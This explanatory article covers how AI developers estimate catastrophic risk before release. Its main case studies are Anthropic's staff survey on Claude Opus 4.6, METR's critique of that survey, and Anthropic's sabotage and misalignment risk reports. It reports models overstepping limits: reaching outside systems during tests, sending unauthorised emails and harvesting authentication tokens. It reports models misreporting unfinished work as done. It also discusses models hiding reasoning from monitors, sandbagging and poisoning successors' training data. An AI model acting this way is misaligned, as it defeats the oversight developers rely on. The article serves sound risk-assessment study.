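# How AI developers estimate the probability of harm before releasing a model

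## Release decisions and the judgements behind them

Before a company releases a new AI model, it assesses whether the model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, making cyberattacks easier or acting against its developer's intentions. Based on this assessment, the company releases the model, releases it with restrictions or holds it back. Most leading developers have a written policy for this process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve of these policies, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments.

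The decision to release a model depends on risk, which the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adopts this definition for AI. Developers can describe severity by pointing to past disasters, as Anthropic does with COVID-19. Probability is harder to estimate, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind developers' safety policies address.

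### From the end of training to release

Testing begins during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, describes the process in detail. Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are copies of the model from different points in training. It judges the level of risk from the version it intends to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because evaluators could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability.

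*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides capability testing into four steps. Evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to do these tasks. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk.

For biological weapons, Anthropic's proxy tasks included long virology problems, virology questions with images, and designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic also measures what people can do with the model's help. In one exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored only slightly higher than the three without, and the graders could not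 reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others.

Safeguards tests check whether the protections around the model work. The protections include classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones), limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. Testers inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the protections. Staff then write up the evidence and their conclusion for the people who can approve a release.

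### The documents and the people who sign

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, describing its capabilities and safeguards. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report that covers all its released models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide on deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. The board and the trust need to give approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, that is, on the argument that Anthropic's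 models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

OpenAI makes release decisions under its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, judges whether the safeguards meet that standard. According to OpenAI's announcement of this version, the group can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

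OpenAI has since added a second document for its legal duties in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was rewriting the framework, so a new version may replace the 2025 text.

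Google DeepMind uses its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 of which appeared in April 2026, and reports its findings model by model, as in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Its process includes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before a broad release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company also reviews safety cases before some large internal rollouts. According to Google (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance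 on internal judgement.

People disagree about how firmly any of this binds a developer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that rule with published arguments about risk. The blogger Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy has no gate before deployment and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument.

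Named officers must approve deployment decisions, and Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Outside that case, no fixed test result obliges the officers to refuse, so the decision depends heavily on how they judge the risk.

### What the tests leave to judgement

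Tests measure what a model can do, and the biological results for Mythos 5.1 show how hard it is to infer from them how often harm will follow. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable. On image questions it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. On a DNA task it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that scores on that task predict whether the designs would work in a laboratory. Experts also disagreed when they rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

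Anthropic had to decide from this evidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It wrote that this was "difficult to say with full confidence", treated the model as if it could, and judged that its safeguards made the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". No test gave this result directly, so someone had to judge how many people would try, how many of them would get past the classifiers, and how many would then succeed only because of the model's help.

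Developers also use judgement earlier, when they interpret test results. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if any model capable of the dangerous act could also do the proxy task, and only if the testers drew out everything the model can do. They thought evaluators might be able to defend both assumptions for misuse by people. They saw no clear way to defend them for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human tester had considered.

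OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is an example of a decision based on inconclusive evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that test results "in addition to expert assessments" had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Such a conclusion can justify precautions without an estimate of how likely an attack is.

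Developers can also change a risk rating when no capability score has changed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act on goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Safeguards can also fail in ways that tests of them do not cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap in the company's biological-weapons classifiers that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. In February 2026, during that period, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", counting the classifiers among the protections. Contractors are a much narrower group than the public, so the gap may have changed the true risk very little. Still, an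 estimate that relies on safeguards needs to allow for the chance that they are not switched on.

### The vocabulary of probability

A subjective probability is how strongly a person believes something will happen, given what they know, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An engineer who thinks a jailbreak within a month is as likely as rolling a six with a fair die has a subjective probability of about 0.17. A colleague with different information may put it at 0.4, and both may have reasoned correctly. Asking people for such judgements by a set procedure is called elicitation. AI testers also use the word to mean drawing out a model's full abilities.

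A point estimate expresses a judgement as one number, such as a 0.3% chance that someone uses a model in a mass-casualty attack within a year of its release. A range has a lower and an upper value, such as 0.05% to 2%, sometimes with a stated confidence. Someone who gives a 90% range believes there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. Without a stated confidence, readers cannot tell whether the range covers all plausible values or only the most likely ones. A range is also harder to interpret when it describes the probability of a single event, because nobody will ever observe the "true" probability.

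Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of forty events and about four occur, the forecaster is well calibrated on those events. Forecasters are overconfident when they are surer than their record justifies. For example, if an evaluator gives 90% ranges for a new model's scores on twenty tests, about eighteen of the scores should fall inside their ranges. If only ten do, the evaluator is overconfident.

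### Why there are no frequencies to count

AI developers lack the kind of record that lets an insurer estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. The harms in question are rare or have never happened, and each model differs from the last, as do its safeguards and users. Many threats also depend on people who adapt, so a safeguard that worked last year may fail once attackers have studied it.

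A clean safety record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a developer has released fifty models without a catastrophe, and each release carried the same independent chance of one. The probability of that record would be about 95% if the chance was 0.1%, 61% if it was 1%, and 8% if it was 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a 5% risk per release, but it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, and that tenfold difference matters a great deal when the harm is mass death. Assuming equal risk also makes the record seem more informative than it is, because newer models are more capable.

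When developers lack frequencies, they first draw on comparable cases. Anthropic argues partly that if earlier models showed no dangerous goals, and the new one resembles them in training and behaviour, experience with the earlier models applies to the new one to some degree. This method works while the resemblance holds, and it is least useful for a model with an ability that no earlier model had.

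Developers can also break the harm into a chain of steps and multiply their probabilities. Say there is a 20% chance that a capable group tries to use the model for an attack, a 10% chance that it gets past the safeguards if it tries, and a 5% chance that it then succeeds because of the model. The estimated probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Developers must estimate each probability after the first as if the earlier steps had happened, since a group able to defeat the safeguards is probably also better than average at the rest.

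Uncertainties in the individual figures also multiply. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the answer could lie anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%. The calculation leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought to list, too. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* takes a related approach to sabotage by AI models. It assesses eight separate pathways, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, but does so in words, without multiplying probabilities.

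In the same report, Anthropic does calculate the expected harm from sabotage that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, for example from 2% to 3%. Expected harm is probability times severity, so the sabotage would add half as much expected harm as the catastrophe risk already carried. The calculation covers the danger if sabotage occurs, but not how likely the sabotage is.

The rest is informed guessing by people who know the model or the threat, such as biosecurity experts, outside evaluators or the developer's own employees. Anthropic, for example, surveyed its employees about Claude Opus 4.6. Such guesses need checking against a track record, and Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that forecasters of AI capabilities had none. Ziosi and colleagues add that the underlying science is unsettled because the technology changes too fast for a stable consensus to form. Reviewers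 given the same evidence may therefore disagree with the developer. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk that its models would automate research.

### Words, a number or a range

A judgement about risk can take the form of a verbal rating, a point estimate or a range. Anthropic's February 2026 report gave verbal ratings to all four threats it covered, ranging from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Based on these ratings, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment passed a cost-benefit test for society.

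Supporters of verbal ratings think that a figure such as 0.3% implies more precision than the evidence supports, and that readers will remember the figure and forget the reasoning. Supporters of numbers answer that one reader may take "low" to mean one in ten and another one in ten thousand, and that an officer who approves a release at "low" is acting on some rough number anyway. Developers can also compare a number with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which a model should not be released, and grade it with a scoring rule once the outcome is known.

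Those who prefer ranges argue that a single figure hides its author's uncertainty. Their critics reply that a range may not settle the decision. If the threshold is 1% and the range runs from 0.05% to 2%, both those who want to release the model and those who want to wait can cite it.

Some people expect staff to be more candid about the probability of harm in words than in numbers, because a number is easier to quote against the company if it becomes public. Others think companies should have to write down a number for that very reason.

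## The staff survey used to assess Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic asked sixteen employees what its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do. Anthropic rated one of the four catastrophic risks in its risk report "very low", based mainly on their answers. METR later saw the questions and published a detailed criticism, so outsiders can trace how Anthropic got from the wording of the survey to the final rating.

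### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The rating concerned automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic worries that models able to do the work of whole research teams could speed up AI, weapons development and other fields enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to leave humans unable to control AI systems. It wrote that the stakes could be higher than for any other threat it covered, and that it had no consensus on how likely such an outcome was.

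Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company, it was far from automating all AI research. Anthropic knows AI research better than other fields and treated progress there as an early warning for the rest. A "no" to the entry-level question would therefore support a very low rating for automated research in general.

Anthropic's tests of research skill could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher, because it passed most of them. A model that fails such a test probably lacks something a researcher needs, but passing doesn't show that it has everything a researcher needs. On one internal set of machine-learning tasks, Opus 4.6 came at or near the top score on most items. On another, made up of scaled-down research projects, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 cut-off below which Anthropic would have ruled out parity.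 The designer of the tests had chosen that cut-off by judgement. The model still failed more than half of the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, solving about 21 of 45 on average.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an earlier "internal model use survey". Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. For Opus 4.6, the company added people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs to make the group more representative.

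Anthropic knew that this kind of evidence was weak. Its separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 quoted the company's own description of such capability judgements as "difficult and subjective". Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 so that compliance with its policy would not depend on these judgements, but the rating for automated research still depended on them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi complained that Anthropic now relied on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions", but added that every other developer's system was worse.

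### The questions and the answers

Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) is the tier of safeguards above the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4.6. The company told respondents in the opening sentence that their answers would be among its "main inputs" in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4 in AI research.

In the question METR regards as the most important, Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, the company's grade for entry-level researchers, within three months, given modest improvements to tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The question appeared in a table whose label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

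Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five by direct message. It reported that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and that the others had a lower opinion of the model after reflection. Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

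Staff also said the model could not manage itself through a loosely defined, week-long task and did not know enough about the organisation to decide which work mattered most. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences that large suggest that respondents used the model in very different ways or understood the question differently.

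### What "under 50%" leaves open

METR graded each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue created real uncertainty about a claim without affecting that conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have affected it. METR found no critical issues. It graded the survey's lowest answer option as a significant issue because people who chose it could have meant any probability from 0 to 50%.

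All sixteen respondents would choose "Unlikely" whether they all put the chance of the event at 0.1% or at 49%. Anthropic could not tell these cases apart from the answers, even though the second probability is 490 times the first. Surveying 1,600 people would not help, because "Unlikely" would still cover both probabilities.

Agreement among respondents does not lower the probability either, because Anthropic's staff were all judging the same event from similar experience. If 49% is the right figure for that event, it stays 49% however many people agree. By contrast, if sixteen people made separate forecasts, each with an independent 49% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were wrong would be about 1 in 90,000.

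After the follow-ups, fifteen of the sixteen respondents thought the model would probably not reach the bar. Their answers are also some evidence of what the rest of the staff thought. If one in six researchers thought the model would probably reach the bar, a random sample of sixteen would include none of them only about 5% of the time. Sixteen matching answers from a random sample would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true share was lower.

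Anthropic did not choose its sample at random, and the answers became nearly unanimous only after it talked to the people who had disagreed. Five of the sixteen respondents (31%) had first picked another answer. If those five meant a probability of 50% or more, the sixteen first answers averaged at least 15.6%, even if the other eleven people all meant zero.

These answers concern whether the model reaches the entry-level bar. For a catastrophe to follow, that ability would also have to speed up research dangerously, and the speed-up would have to end in disaster. If the probability of reaching the bar could be as high as 50%, the later steps together must have a probability below 2% to keep the total under 1%. If the probability of reaching the bar were below 1%, the total would be too, however likely the later steps were. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the later steps are unlikely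 because an entry-level researcher is a long way from a fully automated laboratory, but it gave no figure for them.

METR proposed adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. If fifteen people thought the chance was 2% and one thought it was 40%, all sixteen would give the same answer on the original form. With free percentages, the median would be 2% and the mean 4.4%, and Anthropic could ask the person who said 40% what the others had missed.

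### METR's other objections

METR also doubted that the staff were calibrated, whatever scale they used, and graded this concern as significant. Its trials of AI's effect on developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about how AI changes their work. It especially doubted that people could predict how far better tools could improve the performance of a model they had hardly used, as the three-month question required. Anthropic acknowledged that some respondents' experience came from versions of the model before the final one, and METR asked it to describe in future what access respondents had and for how long. A finer scale would not correct errors in the staff's judgement, but it would make them easier to detect later.

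METR also raised significant objections to Anthropic's reasoning from the survey. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but METR noted that AI could speed up progress dramatically without it. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans only chose the direction. A model that could not decide what to work on would fail Anthropic's test, as would an entry-level researcher with the same weakness, but it could still do the rest of the work.

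METR also said that Anthropic had not argued for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research or cybersecurity. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but suggested that Anthropic support it by comparing models with human experts in each field, running trials of how much AI help improves people's work, or collecting accounts from experts who had tried to automate their own jobs.

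METR graded the survey's title, opening sentence and table label together as a minor issue and recommended neutral wording. It did not object to telling staff what the survey was for, but people who know that their answers will help to rule out a higher safety level may lean towards ruling it out. A label about abilities "we don't expect to see" may also anchor them to a low estimate.

METR also had a minor concern that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Choosing whom to contact can bias the result even without pressure. Suppose two people misread the question and rated the model too high, while two others misread it and rated the model too low. If Anthropic contacts only those who gave high ratings, it corrects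 only the first two mistakes, and the survey makes the model look weaker than the staff think it is. Contacting everyone, or a random few from each side, would avoid this.

METR also considered the sample of sixteen a minor issue and asked for more respondents. A small sample can mislead in either direction, whereas the title, the label and the selective follow-ups could all make the model look less capable. METR graded these problems separately, and together they may be more than minor.

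The original version of the review, which METR recommended to readers in May 2026, contained two further objections. The first, which METR graded as significant, was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. In fact, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The second, which METR considered minor, was that the survey question specified "modest" improvements to scaffolding while the risk report left the word out. The omission makes the result look stronger, because a model that falls short with modest improvements might succeed with large ones. METR dropped both objections from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix both problems.

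### Why METR still agreed with the rating

METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, and that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the risk report alone. It agreed with the rating because of evidence from outside the report.

Some of the outside evidence came from METR's own tests, including its estimates of the longest software tasks the model could complete. The rest came from public use. By the time of the review, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes, an analysis of how staff used it and its scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found this material useful but still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk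 was very low. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have graded some of its objections as critical.

The months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, because many people were trying to get as much as possible out of it and a success would have been hard to hide. But Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it released the model. Developers will also lack it for any model they keep for their own staff or a few partners, so for those models they depend more on tests and on what their employees think.

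### Surveys of later models

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, was such a case, because the company gave access only to selected partners. In the April 2026 system card, Anthropic reported a survey of eighteen employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after clarifying conversations, as they had for Opus 4.6, but held none this time. METR had sent the company a draft list of objections on 25 March. Anthropic did not say whether that was why it skipped the conversations.

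The answers are more informative left unchanged. If the person who thought the model was already good enough counts as 100%, the eighteen answers average at least 17%, even if the thirteen lowest are counted as zero. If those thirteen are all counted as just under 50%, the average is about 53%. Anthropic wrote that the results were consistent with the model not being able to replace an entry-level researcher. An average in that range can be consistent with that conclusion, but it does not support calling the possibility of replacement remote.

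The system card contained few of the changes METR wanted. The sample had grown by two people. Anthropic reported answers only at "already" and "50%", so readers still could not distinguish a respondent who thought 1% from one who thought 40%. It published neither the wording of the question nor how long respondents had used the model. METR had not yet published its review but had already raised its objections privately.

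Anthropic also gave the survey a smaller role in assessing Mythos Preview. By then it defined the danger level for automated research as a model being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, or AI dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview fell short mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, in daily work. It described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching research in progress. It held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The *Alignment Risk Update* on the same model (Anthropic, 2026) assessed misalignment instead, and its list of evidence included audits, monitoring and pilot use but no staff survey.

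A separate survey asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be without AI. The geometric mean, a type of average suited to multipliers, was about 4×. Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall AI progress by less than 2×, and that reaching 2× would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had not explained what the 4× measured. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguished several possible meanings. Staff might mean that having the model was as good as working four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Or they might mean only that their current tasks would take four times as long without it, which is a much weaker claim because people take on extra low-value work when AI makes it quick.

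Redwood Research calculated what the stronger meaning would imply. Its rough formula sets the speed of AI research equal to labour speed to the power of 0.55 times computing power to the power of 0.45. If labour were four times faster and computing power stayed the same, research would go about 2.15 times faster. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to bigger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster. Labour would have to be about 5.3 times faster for overall progress to reach Anthropic's 2× threshold. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research also found 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for labour. With these, the same fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.3× or 2.1×, so the choice of exponent determines whether it crosses the threshold. Redwood Research's own estimate of the labour speed-up was only about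 1.55×.

Redwood Research therefore asked Anthropic to publish the exact question, say how long people spent answering it, or let an outside organisation run the survey. It also preferred a sample of people who had thought carefully about forecasting to a representative one. METR wanted more respondents, and Anthropic had broadened its sample for Opus 4.6 to make it more representative. A broader sample can reduce the influence of enthusiasts, but it can also include people who have never considered what a drop-in replacement would have to do.

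In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos Preview and carried over its earlier conclusion, as it had for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did go beyond Mythos Preview. In its assessment of automated research for that model, Anthropic reported no staff survey on replacing researchers and again relied on daily use. It supported its judgement with failures from a sample of 886 uses. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not.

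Readers can check these examples more easily than an employee's unexplained estimate, but they cannot turn them into a probability, because a model that often fails to check its work might still speed up research greatly. Anthropic also used internal measures of acceleration that include productivity estimates, but said that competition made it hard to be fully open about them. METR tested an early version of the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time and information.

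According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

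## The case for a verbal rating with a written argument

AI developers mostly state their conclusions about catastrophic risk in words, and Anthropic publishes unusually long arguments for its ratings. Its August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages and gives ratings such as "low". Defenders of this practice value the argument more than the rating, because readers can find a faulty step in an argument and tell the developer, whereas they can do little with a number alone except accept or reject it.

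### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its first full argument of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these two points were enough, so they also assessed the main routes to sabotage one by one.

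Anthropic wrote the report as practice, since its policy required such a case only for models above a capability level that the company had not yet reached. Bowman and colleagues called it a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the risk they saw, not arguing that it was below a level fixed in advance. An exact figure is less necessary when there is no fixed limit to meet.

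In February 2026 Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In rare cases the model had sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, and during internal pilot use it had aggressively collected authentication tokens, the credentials that let software log in to other systems. Anthropic said the model was trying to complete its tasks by any means and that better prompting could correct this.

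The August rating of "low" covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) linked the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

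Anthropic found those three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case among them, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had rated that model's risk "very low" without knowing about the incident. The rating may still have been right, since one break-in during a test is far from a catastrophe, but it relied on records that nobody had fully searched. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. When it published the August rating, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

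Anthropic chose "low" in August because it had become less certain, not because it had concluded that its argument had failed. Its separate claims still implied a "very low" risk from the pathways it had studied. Doubt about an argument can raise a risk estimate even when the argument is probably sound. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk is 0.01% if it is sound and 2% if it is not. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the figure from the argument alone, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

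The ratings are not directly comparable, because Anthropic was assessing more capable models and changed its categories. The 2025 report covered nine pathways to sabotage, and the 2026 reports covered eight, leaving out leaks meant to harm the developer. In November Anthropic still rated misalignment risk "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi tentatively agreed but called such assessments "a function of vibes".

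### The August 2026 argument, term by term

Anthropic set out to estimate the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations despite its safeguards. It counted a computation as misaligned if the computation could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. A computation could count even if nobody had observed it.

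Anthropic divided this harm into three amounts and added them together:

- harm through the eight listed pathways, such as poisoning the training data of future models
- harm through any route not on the list
- harm from misalignment that a person or an AI had planted on purpose

It then divided the harm from the eight pathways according to the kind of misalignment that would cause it. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of inputs, so testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions so narrow that testing could miss it, such as when a model handles one government's files.

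For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic expressed these terms in words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
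| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Anthropic rated the probability of known misalignment as high because it had seen examples. It rated the harm as low because the models seemed to be trying too hard to do their assigned tasks, and it had no evidence that they were misbehaving in secret.

Four lines of evidence supported the "very low" probability of pervasive misalignment. Earlier models with similar training had not shown it, which made it "unlikely". Anthropic had deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and their misbehaviour was easy to spot, which made a hidden case "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also judged pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely" after reviewing how it had trained Mythos 5 and Model 2, and "unlikely" after testing their behaviour. It had become less confident in the evidence from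 the deliberately misaligned models after a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which followed failures at OpenAI.

Anthropic made similar but weaker arguments about context-dependent misalignment, because rare behaviour is harder to find. It also argued that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models were not capable enough.

The argument that safeguards would prevent most of the harm had four steps. A model that wanted to do harm would probably need many attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then act. If each of twenty attempts had an independent 10% chance of detection, Anthropic would have about an 88% chance of noticing at least one. But if every attempt happened where nobody was monitoring, more attempts would not make detection more likely.

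Much of the argument depends on models lacking strong "covert capabilities", which Anthropic defined as the ability to "intentionally undermine the various oversight mechanisms" that it relies on. A long search that finds no misbehaviour is good evidence of its absence only if models cannot hide it. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities, and that these capabilities might be stronger than it believed.

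### What reviewers can do with an argument

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR separately graded the information behind each main claim in the October 2025 report and the quality of the reasoning, and stated whether it agreed with the claim. It agreed with the conclusion on all nine pathways but only "mostly agreed" with two of Anthropic's three general claims.

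One of those two was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic relied partly on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR pointed out that a simple bad aim might never appear there, because a model could act on it by something like instinct. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4 and still agreed with the rating, but became slightly less confident in it.

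METR could also say which evidence did not support the claim it was meant to support. Anthropic had counted Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work, but METR thought this was barely evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since stronger models get more access and so more chances for sabotage. METR answered that a model might have reason to mislead researchers about trends in its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity.

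An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting and reviews led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes to training, including some meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful. METR could not have helped in this way if Anthropic had published only a probability, such as 0.05%.

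METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would change the conclusion. Without that statement, a developer can lose one supporting point after another and keep the same rating, because nobody knows which points the rating depended on.

Outsiders without special access can also check an argument. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi went through the August claims in order and accepted several, but rejected the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from pervasive misalignment it had not discovered. He argued that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic must have been badly wrong about its models, and its safeguards would probably have failed too. For the product, Anthropic had to estimate the share of harm prevented assuming its tests had already missed the problem.

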